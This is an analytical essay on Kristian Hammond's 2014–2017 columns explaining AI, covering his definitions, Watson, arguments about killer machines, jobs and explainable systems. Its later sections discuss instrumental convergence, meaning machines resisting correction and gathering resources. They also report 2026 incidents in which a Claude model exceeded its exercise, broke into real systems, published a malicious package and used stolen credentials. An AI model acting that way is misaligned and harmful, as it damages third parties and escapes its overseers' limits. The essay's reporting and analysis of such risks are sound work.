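# Kristian Hammond's columns explaining artificial intelligence to general readers, 2014–2017

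## Hammond, his columns and their definition of AI

Kristian Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who wrote short columns between 2014 and 2017 explaining artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. He had studied philosophy and then computer science at Yale, founded the University of Chicago's AI laboratory, and joined Northwestern in 1998. In 2010, as Morris recounts in *Riding the AI Wave* (2025), he and his colleague Larry Birnbaum launched Narrative Science, a company whose software, Quill, turned data into readable prose, a technique called natural language generation. Hammond was the company's chief scientist while he wrote the columns, so he had a commercial interest in the technology he was explaining, which he later acknowledged and defended.

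Hammond was responding to two fears about AI, that it would threaten human survival and that it would take people's jobs. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk was calling for regulation. The psychologist Klein wrote in *Domination Versus Domestication* (2015) that "we are hearing a lot" about superintelligent machines. On jobs, the World Economic Forum's *What impact will artificial intelligence have on our jobs?* (2015) warned of a threat to society itself and noted that Foxconn, which makes the iPhone, was installing 30,000 robots a year. Some of the concern about jobs was about Hammond's own company, Narrative Science. Business Insider India's *Inside Narrative Science* (2014) had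 a subtitle about putting journalists out of work, and Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) used the firm as an example of the risk to white-collar jobs.

### What he expected, and what he wrote

In a December 2014 interview with the technology site Dataconomy, published as *Why AI Isn't Going to Kill You Or Steal Your Job* (McNulty, 2014), Hammond said that machines would become at least as intelligent as people, "Maybe in my lifetime." He reasoned that people are causal beings and computers exist in the same causal world.

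He argued this more strongly in *How machines and humans will coexist in the future* (2015). He wrote that optimists about work tend to argue that new jobs will replace old ones, that machines will take only part of our work, or that people will always have to design the next machine. In his view, all of these arguments assume that machines will always lack something, whether creativity, empathy or self-awareness. He saw no reason to believe any of those gaps would last. He borrowed a remark from Margaret Boden, a founder of cognitive science, that the only alternative to modelling thought on a machine is to believe that minds are the product of "magic".

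This is a reasonable argument that intelligent machines are possible, but it gives no date and moves quickly from "minds are part of the causal world" to "a computer can do what minds do". Someone can accept the first claim and deny the second without believing in magic. The best-known example is the philosopher John Searle, discussed below. Hammond's calm about killer machines is also more interesting than the usual kind because he did not expect the machines to stay stupid. His other steady theme was that intelligent machines must be able to explain themselves.

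Most of the pieces appear, with dates, on Hammond's page in Northwestern University's *Faculty Directory*. Twelve are columns for the trade magazine Computerworld:

- 10 April 2015: *What is artificial intelligence?*
- 11 May 2015: *The A.I. Ecosystem*
- 19 June 2015: *How Artificial Intelligence Explains Analytics*
- 12 September 2015: *Why artificial intelligence is succeeding: Then and now*
- 26 October 2015: *How machines and humans will coexist in the future*
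- 9 November 2015: *Why I'll Never Visit the Gym Without a Data Scientist*
- 2 December 2015: *Stop Drowning Your Data Scientists in Drudgery*
- 12 May 2016: *Don't Make Poets Become Programmers* (the directory gives 2015, but places it among the 2016 pieces, so the year is probably a slip)
- 13 July 2016: *Conversation as Interface: The 5 Types of Chatbots*
- 21 September 2016: *Artificial Intelligence, APIs and the Transformation of Computer Science*
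- 12 January 2017: *Artificial Intelligence: Transparency Isn't Just a Trend*
- 8 February 2017: *Why this company will help change the future of artificial intelligence*

The rest went to other outlets:

- Re/code: *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence: The Moral Compass of a Machine* (13 April 2016) and *Teaching Machines to Avoid Our Mistakes* (29 April 2016)
- International Institute for Analytics: *The Intelligent Systems Eco-System* (21 April 2016), *How Artificial Intelligence Explains Analytics* (19 May 2016), *Choosing an Artificial Intelligence Solution* (20 July 2016) and *AI and Cognitive Computing Systems in Financial Services* (20 September 2016)
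- TechCrunch: *5 Unexpected Sources of Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (10 December 2016)
- Harvard Business Review: *Please Don't Hire a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* (29 March 2017)
- The Mark News: *The Future of Work* (undated)

In October 2015 Hammond mentioned having "argued earlier" that machines should explain themselves. Going by its title, the June column is the likeliest place.

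### A definition by behaviour

Hammond began his April 2015 column, *What is artificial intelligence?*, by complaining of "a lot of noise" about slaughter, lost jobs and whether anyone could build a truly intelligent system at all. He defined AI as a branch of computer science whose goal is to get computers to do things that people normally do, in particular the things we associate with acting intelligently. By his definition, a program counts as AI if it does something that we would think intelligent in a person. How the program does it doesn't matter, because "it doesn't have to be smart like us."

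There is nothing eccentric in this. Most definitions of AI refer to behaviour that we would call intelligent in a human, according to Oxford University Press's *What is artificial intelligence?*, and John McCarthy, who coined the term, described the aim in much the same way in 1955. (Hammond dated the coinage to the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and called McCarthy a Stanford researcher. InformIT's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* places it a year earlier, in the grant application for that conference, when McCarthy was teaching at Dartmouth.)

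Loukides and Lorica, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, call defining AI impossible, partly because we don't understand human intelligence. Hammond's behavioural test avoids that difficulty. We can use it without defining intelligence, as long as we recognise intelligent behaviour when a person shows it. But the test is too broad. A pocket calculator passes it, because long division takes some intelligence when a person does it.

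Hammond didn't stick to the 2015 test. In a short piece for Northwestern's alumni magazine, *My Northwestern Direction* (2016), he described AI as "the modeling of uniquely human capabilities on computers." "Modeling" brings back the question of how the program works, which he had set aside a year before, and a capability stops being "uniquely human" once a computer acquires it. He may just have been writing loosely for alumni, but he also judged chatbots by how they work when he told Morris in 2025, "They aren't reasoning. They just hold words together." This doesn't flatly contradict the 2015 test, which is only for deciding what counts as AI. Still, a reader who had learned from Hammond to look at what a system does would want to know which problems chatbots fail to solve.

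### Strong, weak and in between

Hammond defined AI without regard to how a machine works, but he did consider this when he sorted researchers into camps by how closely they want their machines to follow human thought.

Hammond used the term "strong AI" for attempts to simulate human reasoning exactly. A successful program would also explain how people think, but in 2015 he knew of no real example. Weak AI aims only to build a system that does the job. His example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, which played at master level but not as people do, so its success taught us nothing about human thinking. Between the two he put work that takes human reasoning as a guide without trying to copy it, and he thought most of the powerful work of the day belonged there. One example was IBM's question-answering system Watson, whose designers had noticed that people often reach conclusions by accumulating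 evidence, without firm rules. Another was Google's work on deep learning, in which layers of simple units loosely inspired by neurons learn to recognise images or speech.

Hammond's use of "strong" and "weak" AI will mislead readers who know the terms from philosophy. Searle introduced them in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* to discuss whether a machine has a mind. For Searle, strong AI is the thesis that a computer running the right program literally understands things, and weak AI is the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. The two schemes overlap a little on strong AI, since Searle also took it to imply that programs explain human thought. They are nearly opposite on weak AI, which for Hammond means AI that reveals nothing about human thinking.

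The difference matters for Hammond's prediction of machines as intelligent as people. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepted that brains are physical, causal things, but argued that a simulation of a brain need not have the brain's powers, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. So a perfect simulation of human cognition would be strong AI for Hammond but, according to Searle, might still have no mind. Boden's "magic" doesn't answer this objection, because Searle was not appealing to magic. Under the behavioural definition, Hammond could dismiss the objection for intelligence, but it is harder to dismiss for consciousness, which he had listed among the things machines might come to have.

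The middle camp is the weakest of the three. Hammond wrote that Watson notices patterns and adds up evidence "just like people". According to *One Man's Dream of Fusing A.I. With Common Sense* (2022), David Ferrucci, who led the team that built Watson, saw that it had no semblance of understanding and no line of reasoning with which to explain an answer. Both descriptions can be true, because Hammond was sorting systems by what inspired their designers, and that criterion is easy to meet. Chess players also look ahead, for example, so Deep Blue could easily fit in the middle camp too.

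### How Watson added up evidence

Watson was the great AI success of the day, having beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in 2011. Hammond gave his fullest account of it in *Why artificial intelligence is succeeding*. Watson's method relied on people writing the same fact in many ways. It first analysed the question to identify its elements and how they were related. It then built thousands of patterns from the question's words and searched an enormous body of text for passages that matched them. Each match counted as a small piece of evidence for an answer, and Watson added up the evidence to give every candidate answer a score.

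In an invented and much simplified example, a program has to find out who first reached the South Pole. It makes patterns such as "X reached the South Pole first" and "X won the race to the Pole", looks for sentences that fit, and notes the name in place of X. Suppose every matching sentence names either Roald Amundsen, the right answer, or Robert Scott, the wrong one, and has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. Amundsen comes out ahead about 68 times in 100 with five matches, and about 98 times in 100 with 101 matches. The program does better only because it has more sentences to count. No single sentence is more trustworthy than before, and the program still understands nothing about explorers or poles.

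This is why Hammond tied Watson's accuracy to the volume of text. He argued that Watson would probably not find the fact in a form it could use if it had only a few documents, and that a stray error among them could seriously affect its answer. In a large collection, correct statements would outweigh the errors.

Correct answers outnumber the errors only under certain conditions, which Hammond didn't spell out. If the 60 percent in the example were 40, the same arithmetic would make the program wrong 98 times in 100. The sources must also be independent. If a thousand web pages copy one mistake from each other, the program counts one error a thousand times. Hammond ran into a related problem ten years later. Before a trip to New Orleans in March 2025, he asked an AI-powered search engine about a partial solar eclipse, and it wrongly answered that the moon would cover 82 percent of the sun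 that afternoon. He explained to Morris that the engine had described the previous year's eclipse because there had been more reporting of it. Such search engines work differently from Watson, but they can similarly favor the answer that has been written about most.

### Data and computing power over new ideas

Hammond's larger purpose in September 2015 was to explain why AI was suddenly working. The field had repeatedly raised high hopes and then collapsed, and he listed the approaches that had disappointed: expert systems (programs built from rules that specialists supplied), neural networks, various logics and statistical models. He argued that the core techniques had not changed much, and he thought there was little new AI in Watson. The old techniques had failed because they needed computing capacity, processing speed and quantities of data that had only since become available.

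Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* takes the same view, reporting that Google cut its speech-recognition errors from 23 percent to 8 percent in two years by using neural networks, with "no scientific breakthrough". But Hammond's claim goes too far when applied to AI's whole history. According to a history of the field in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability. The later move to probabilistic methods changed the thinking about how to build these systems, and more computing power alone would not have turned an expert system into Watson. His claim holds up much better for neural networks, an old idea that needed better hardware to work well.

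In *Why this company will help change the future of artificial intelligence* (February 2017), Hammond moved from explaining AI to forecasting where it would go. Machines had learned to recognise things, he wrote, and the next step was to get them to reason about what they recognised. He believed that the science for this was "already in our hands" and that only the right engineers were missing. His candidate was Ferrucci, whose new company, Elemental Cognition, had just announced that it would build systems that truly understand language. Hammond thought most other firms that claimed to be working on general machine intelligence were "trying to prove a point", while Ferrucci was trying to solve a problem.

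Four months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Whether that counts against Hammond depends on what one calls science. The transformer rearranged existing parts, and most of what followed came from giving it more text and computing power, which fits his 2015 account. But it was a new design, and nobody had it in February 2017. Hammond was wrong about who would achieve breadth. It came from companies that set out to build general systems, the kind he had dismissed.

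### Narrow and general AI

The last distinction in Hammond's April 2015 column is between narrow and general AI. He defined narrow AI as a system designed for a particular task, and general AI as one of the "few systems" designed to reason across many kinds of problem. A program that recommends products differs from one that learns to recognise images, and both differ from one that weighs evidence to reach a decision. As an example, Hammond wrote that he might not want the system that was brilliant at finding the nearest gas station to perform his medical diagnostics as well.

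This described the field accurately in 2015, when complaints about AI's narrowness were already old. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an earlier lament that AI had produced only "dumb specialists in small domains".

By 2026 the example no longer illustrates two different systems. One general-purpose model with access to a map service can find the gas station and, without being rebuilt, discuss a set of symptoms and suggest what might be causing them. Hammond's categories also fit such a model poorly, because he sorted systems by what their makers designed them to do. Language models develop a wide range of abilities from training that starts with a very narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text. In 2015 it was natural to assume that a narrow training task would produce a narrow system.

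The sceptic Larson (2025) has proposed an intermediate category, "Wide AI", for systems that have broad conversational range but fall short of general intelligence, and that he still considers automation. The label is useful, but "conversational" understates the range of models that also write software and use other programs to carry out long tasks. Larson's objection that these systems are still automation concerns how they work, which is irrelevant under Hammond's definition.

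The warning that Hammond attached to the distinction still holds. He wrote that people go wrong when they take a result in one area as if it covered the whole of intelligent behaviour. His gas-station example was about what he would trust, and it applies even when one model offers both abilities, because skill at directions is no evidence of skill at diagnosis. If anything, the mistake is easier to make now, because a model can give good and bad answers equally fluently. Morris gives a medical example in which the speech-to-text software that doctors use to take notes sometimes guesses at what comes next and puts false details into the patient's record.

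The warning also applies to failures. Hammond keeps a collection of screenshots of wildly wrong chatbot answers. They are good evidence that one shouldn't take such answers on trust, but they reveal little about what the same systems can do on a different problem.

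## Why Hammond thought fears of killer machines were misplaced

In his April 2015 column, Hammond dismissed as noise the warnings that hyper-intelligent machines would slaughter us. He argued against them elsewhere, in a December 2014 interview with McNulty and an April 2016 Re/code piece on machine ethics. In the interview, he was answering Elon Musk, who had said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a remark that PBS later broadcast. In the Re/code piece, much of which appears in Northwestern University's *Hammond Pens Op-ed on Artificial Intelligence & Ethics*, he went beyond reassurance and predicted that machines would have "truer moral compasses" than people.

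Hammond expected machines to surpass people, so he couldn't reassure readers by saying that this would never happen. In *How machines and humans will coexist in the future*, he followed Boden's argument that minds are either part of the causal world or magic. He then raised the question of what happens once a system can do everything we do and do it better, but left the answer as "an argument for another day". Boden's argument doesn't help with that question, because if ordinary causes produce minds, they also produce those minds' goals, and nothing guarantees that a mind somebody builds will share ours. Hammond's calm therefore depends almost entirely on his view of machines' goals.

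### Designers choose the goals

Hammond told McNulty that a true AI would have a "goal structure" and that people had complete flexibility in what they built. He said they only needed to make "don't kill everybody" one of the higher-priority goals.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book had done much to spread the alarm, also denied that intelligence brings any particular ambition with it. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He listed the designers' intentions as one way to predict what a superintelligent machine would do, provided that they can make it stably pursue the goals they set. Hammond took that condition for granted, but Bostrom thought it hard to meet, and suggested that it is probably easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits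 of pi than one that values human welfare.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained part of the difficulty mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Suppose a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. Russell wrote that the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. This happens because the variables affect each other, so the system will make any change to the omitted variables, however harmful, that improves its objective even slightly.

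*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible. If the airport is 30 kilometres away, the trip takes 30 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour and 10 minutes at 180, so the car drives at 180, or faster if it can. The calculation gives no weight to the passenger's nausea or to pedestrians' lives. A ban on running people over, like the instruction "Don't kill everybody", fixes one variable and leaves the rest free, so the designers must also account for nausea, shortcuts across farm fields and anything else they may have overlooked.

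Hammond himself gave a good counterexample to his rule. He said that at least a third of American marriages came from online dating, which meant that algorithms were already influencing the country's "breeding habits". He joked that if he were an AI, he would take over the matchmaking instead of blowing anyone up, and pair off nice, calm people until the whole species was calm for the rest of time. Such an AI would never break Hammond's rule, but it would still take control of humanity's future without anyone's consent.

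Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a machine with almost any long-term goal has reason to protect itself, prevent changes to its goals and acquire resources, even if its designers gave it no such aims. The machine is more likely to reach its goal if it still exists later, still has the same goal and has more resources. Giving it a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paper clips could go on using resources indefinitely to check that it had made 32. Russell drew the same conclusion in a passage that appears in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, writing that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to gain resources in order to succeed in its assigned task.

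The strongest objection to Hammond's position is that a machine might try to prevent changes to its goals. Designers usually get goals roughly right by building something, watching it fail and correcting it. They may not get a second attempt if the machine has a reason to resist correction and is able to.

Hammond could have replied that Bostrom's reasoning applies best to a machine that pursues a fixed goal over a long period, and much less to one that does a bounded job and stops. His company sold the second kind, and he asked what its report-writing software, Quill, was going to do: "Explain someone to death?" If people have complete flexibility, they can keep building things like Quill. But everyone would have to make that choice, and there is an obvious market for machines that pursue long-term goals without supervision.

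### The paper-clip factory

Bostrom's most famous example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, so it turns everything it can reach into them, including people. In two sentences of the Re/code piece, Hammond called such a machine "badly designed" and said it probably shouldn't concern us, because the systems that manage most office printer queues are smarter than that.

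The label was reasonable for his purpose. He wanted to discuss moral dilemmas, so he first set aside cases in which a machine does harm without facing one. He wrote that a self-driving car that hits a crowd because its sensors missed the people is broken, and that its designers and manufacturers are responsible. The paper-clip machine belongs in the same group because it faces no dilemma between making clips and protecting people.

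But calling the paper-clip machine badly designed mostly restates the fear. Bostrom and Russell also think it is badly designed. They worry that people will build a very powerful machine with a bad design because a good one is hard to specify and the flaw is hard to see beforehand.

Hammond meant his printer-queue remark to fill this gap by making the dangerous machine too stupid to be dangerous. But he conflated being better at making decisions with making better decisions, which Russell distinguished in an essay for Edge. Russell wrote that the paper-clip machine may invent "incredible technologies" in pursuit of a ridiculous goal, but its decisions are "still just plain dumb". He therefore agreed with Hammond that the machine is stupid, in the sense that its goal is stupid. But a stupid goal doesn't make the machine any worse at finding ways to achieve it, and a system that can convert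 the planet into paper clips is better at planning than a printer queue.

A better argument, close to Hammond's, is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would presumably understand that the person who ordered paper clips didn't want to become one. A product that took every instruction absurdly literally would also fail at thousands of ordinary jobs, and lose its customers, long before anyone gave it real power. Some of Russell's reasons for optimism in the same essay support this. People have left an enormous record of what they do and how they feel about it, companies have strong economic incentives to get values right, and learning human values doesn't seem inherently harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

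Today's language models support the part of the argument about understanding. They readily recognise that nobody wants the world turned into paper clips. But that knowledge does not necessarily govern what a system does, and orthogonality is about this gap between understanding and behaviour.

### "Truer moral compasses"

Most of the Re/code piece is about cases where every choice breaks the same rule. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put preventing harm to humans above obedience and obedience above self-preservation, give a machine no guidance when someone will die whatever it does. Hammond used two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to another track, where it will kill one, and most people would switch it. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large bystander in front of the trolley,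 which most people refuse to do.

Hammond considered the two cases morally the same, because both take one life to save five and only the feelings differ. He pointed out that most people think they would push if there were enough victims on the track, and that we would comfort someone who had done it by telling them they did the right thing. He concluded that people generally know what is right but are unwilling to bear the consequences of doing it. A utilitarian machine, one that chooses whatever produces the best total outcome, would "run the numbers and do the right thing" without hesitating.

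This makes machines better than people at following a moral code, which doesn't mean they have a truer moral compass. Hammond wrote that they would act on whatever code we gave them. The options he listed were saving as many people as possible, putting "women, children and Nobel laureates first", and scoring each individual by education, criminal history and social media mentions. Many people would find the last one monstrous, and a machine that followed it without hesitation would be worse than one that hesitated.

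Hammond's exception for doctors is harder to defend. He accepted that a doctor must not kill a patient to distribute the organs, even if more people would survive, and explained this by the special code that protects patients. Lawyers, religious leaders and soldiers have their own codes, and he expected machines in such roles to have "overlays" on the basic calculation. But in the organ case, as in the push, one person dies and several are saved. The doctor's role can't be what makes the killing wrong, because it would be just as wrong for a plumber to kill a stranger and deliver the organs to the hospital.

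A more natural explanation is that the plumber uses a person's body as a means of saving others. The same is true of pushing the bystander but not of pulling the switch, where the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty. If so, the reluctance to push may reflect a real moral consideration that Hammond's calculation leaves out. He could answer that killing for organs is wrong because people would stop trusting hospitals and more would die in the end. That answer is still utilitarian, but it requires the machine to predict the effects of its policy on a whole society, which is much harder than counting people on a track. The same reasoning might also forbid the push, since few of us would want to stand on a platform next to a robot that might sacrifice us to save others.

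Another question is whose numbers to use. The Moral Machine, an online survey by researchers at MIT, asked visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Awad writes in *Your (future) car's moral compass* that more than four million people from 233 countries and territories visited it between June 2016 and December 2017, and that the team wondered whether the answers could help build "a new kind of moral compass". The results, published in *Nature* in 2018, fit Hammond's simplest rule, because people nearly everywhere favoured sparing the larger group. They agreed less on his more nuanced options. For instance, the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in countries such as Japan and Taiwan. Hammond can't simply defer to a survey anyway, because he thinks the popular answer about pushing is mistaken.

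Eckersley raised a more technical objection in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. When several goals matter and none reduces to another, results from ethics appear to rule out any formal definition of a good outcome that never violates a strong moral intuition. Hammond was willing to violate intuitions, so this doesn't refute him, but somebody still has to decide which ones to violate, and that decision can't be made by arithmetic alone.

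Hammond ended with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves one falling woman, abandoning the job of stopping an AI that has enslaved humanity. He wanted the robot to say that it couldn't save her because it had to save everyone else. The film is an awkward choice because the AI that enslaves humanity has also calculated that protecting the species requires sacrificing some people and restricting the freedom of the rest.

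### Too early to regulate, and nearer dangers

Hammond also told McNulty that it was "absurdist" to regulate something that was still only an idea. He thought the time to consider constraints would come when genuine, complete AI systems were closer. He was much more worried about New York being under water in 30 years.

Others shared Hammond's view. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying that many researchers put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the fear to seeing better combustion engines and concluding that warp drives would soon follow. The philosopher Luciano Floridi said that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering superintelligence, which is probably the best argument for Hammond's side. Anyone writing rules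 in 2014 would have had to guess what kind of machine they were for, and few people then would have guessed a program trained to predict text.

Hammond could use only some of this, because he thought the machines might arrive in his lifetime, which is not obviously later than the 30 years he gave for New York. His ranking of the two dangers must therefore depend on how likely a hostile machine is, which is the question the argument about goals addresses.

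Robert Hart, who wrote the Undark article, replied that Bostrom's case depended on superintelligence being possible and on the need to think about the problem in advance, not on superintelligence being near. In the Edge essay, Russell gave the example of nuclear physics, where Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. One case doesn't prove much, because many technologies have taken far longer than their enthusiasts hoped. But Hammond's objection to premature regulation doesn't apply to what Russell was asking for, which was research on aligning machines with human values, and research is most useful before anyone knows the answer.

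The smaller danger in the New York comparison could still be real. The comparison matters only if attention and money are scarce, and Hart noted that the critics had offered no evidence that talk of superintelligence was taking either away from present problems. The argument is still popular, though. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

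Hammond's advice to wait until the machines are closer before discussing constraints requires someone to notice when they are. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) conceded that alignment was a major unsolved problem but found "plenty of time" to solve it, because there was no sign that AI agents could do AI research even at the level of a human technician. Sixteen months later, the independent evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the AI company Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which by Hammond's own test meant it was time to discuss constraints.

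### Misbehaving machines in 2026

By then there was also evidence on whether designers can give machines the goals they intend. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

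In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an email account but needed a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. That failed, but it found a free email provider, opened an account on the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

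Much of this fits Hammond's picture. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination between models. The company also traced part of the problem to a design decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and stopping. It released the version without those exercises, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Newer models did better in a simulated rerun. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, though the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour and all three figures may be too high.

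But the models did harm by sticking to the task, as Russell had warned. "Badly designed" is a fair description of Mythos 5, but it offers little comfort, because its designers were skilled and actively trying to prevent such behaviour. They made a trade-off between caution and usefulness that seemed reasonable, their tests before release didn't reveal the problem, and they still haven't found a single root cause. The problem also wasn't confined to one faulty set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

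None of this amounts to a threat to humanity. In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as only "low", although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, points out that the rating had been "very low" before. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk was low. Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but didn't.

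They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behaviour. Hammond's reassurance, by contrast, was meant to cover machines as clever as us or cleverer, which would be harmless because of their goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about their successors. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

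## Machines as partners that must explain themselves

Hammond took the fear of losing jobs to machines more seriously than the fear of killer machines. He reviewed the usual reassurances about jobs in *How machines and humans will coexist in the future*, but they did not satisfy him. His example of technology creating jobs as it destroys them was the cotton gin. It ended the cleaning of cotton by hand, but farmers then grew so much more cotton that the work shifted to picking it. The example is unfortunate, since most of the pickers were enslaved. He called the claim that people will always have to design the next machine "particularly presumptuous", because technologists who make it are predicting that machines will do many things but never the work of technologists.

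He found both arguments reasonable, along with the claim that machines will take only some of the work, but he objected that all three assume machines will always lack something. The argument from history, unlike the other two, doesn't need that assumption. Even if machines are better at everything, people can keep paid work, though not necessarily well-paid work, as long as there are too few machines to do it all.

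### From jobs to work

Ten months earlier, Hammond had reassured McNulty that AI was "not going to take over jobs; it's going to take over work." By work he meant dull tasks such as writing routine reports. If software wrote those, the people who used to write them could search the data for things nobody had found yet. But an employer might keep one person to do the searching and let the others go.

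Hammond was blunter in *The Future of Work*, an opinion piece for The Mark News. The Peruvian Times ran it dated 25 July without a year, but the subject suggests 2015 or 2016. Hammond wrote that "we are certainly going to need fewer people to do more work", so either jobs would disappear, or people would work shorter weeks or move from task to task. He expected the outcome to depend more on politics than on technology. He was more interested in how people would work with machines that might be as clever as they are, and his answer was partnership.

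His example is a report on a day's trading in energy shares. The machine writes up the numbers in under a second, while a person would need a couple of hours and would be more likely to make a mistake. It reports that the sector rose 1.12 percent and beat the market by 1.42 percentage points, and that one company's shares had risen 8.6 percent in a week. An analyst then adds that the company's rise seems to come from higher oil prices and 18 months of cost-cutting, which the machine couldn't have written because it had only the numbers.

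The report also needs explaining in a way that Hammond probably didn't intend. It lists the Dow and the S&P 500 as up 0.5 percent and the NASDAQ as down 0.3 percent, so the energy sector beat the Dow and the S&P by only 62 basis points. The figure of 142 basis points is right only if "the market" means the NASDAQ, which is full of technology companies and is an odd benchmark for oil. A reader could learn this only by doing the subtraction or asking the machine. Hammond wanted machines that could always answer "And why do you think that?", and he compared opaque systems to passive-aggressive co-workers.

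Hammond concluded that such partnerships would produce the best results, so "we will always be part of the equation." But he had found this same assumption beneath the three reassurances, and had even listed man-machine partnership as a version of the claim that machines will take only some of the work. Today a language model with access to the news can write the analyst's sentence too. Hammond was more consistent in the October column, where he looked ahead to a day when people's work is "simply unnecessary" and still wanted machines to explain themselves, because otherwise people would follow orders without knowing the reasons.

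### Three levels of explanation

In his transparency column, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hammond turned this wish into a rule: "do not deploy an intelligent system if you cannot explain its reasoning." He didn't expect users to follow the algorithm in detail, but he thought they should know what the system is doing, what data it needs and what reasoning supports its decisions. He reported that academics, businesses and government, who rarely agree, were all starting to ask for this.

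Hammond set out three levels of capability, using fraud detection as his main example. At the best level, "explain and consider", a system that looks for fraudulent vendors lists the features that led to an alert and explains why each suggests fraud. The user can also ask "What about X?" to give the system a new fact and see what difference it makes. At the next level, articulation, users can't probe the system, but it shows them which transactions set off the alert and how they fit together, without burying them in ten thousand pieces of evidence. The minimum is an audit trail, labelled "audibility" in the column, presumably a misprint for "auditability". Users may never see this record, but the analysts who designed the system can inspect it when something goes wrong.

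Many systems of the time couldn't explain their decisions. Hammond accepted their use where nobody needs a reason, such as tagging faces in Facebook photos. He ruled them out for mortgages, however accurate they were, because an applicant who questioned the decision would get no useful explanation. His rule sensibly depends on the stakes, but the same technique can be used where the stakes are much higher. Police have arrested innocent people because face recognition, the technique used to tag photos, produced a mistaken match.

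In mortgage lending, American law already required the kind of explanation Hammond wanted. Lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system actually scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The requirement was based partly on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. These explanations are roughly at Hammond's middle level, since the applicant learns which factors counted but can't ask "What about X?"

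Hammond's company, Narrative Science, sold machine-written explanations, and he raised the conflict of interest himself. He said its founders started it because they already believed transparency was essential. Outsiders can't check this, but his argument that machines must explain themselves doesn't depend on it.

A bigger problem is that he treated two kinds of explanation as one. Quill explained data, as in the energy report, whereas his rule is about systems explaining their own reasoning. Software like Quill could turn a black box's output into excellent prose without revealing anything about how the box produced it.

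### Biased people and biased machines

One reason to want explanations is to catch bias, and Hammond's emphasis on this changed during 2016. In April he published *Teaching Machines to Avoid Our Mistakes* in Re/code, and Northwestern's *Hammond Pens Op-ed on Intelligent Systems* includes a long extract. The year before, he had joined a United Nations working group on autonomous weapons. The group discussed proportionality, meaning how many casualties a military goal can justify, and assumed that no machine should make that judgement. Hammond accepted that the group's arguments were valid for the machines of the time, but he was surprised by its "unshakeable belief" that people are good at making such judgements.

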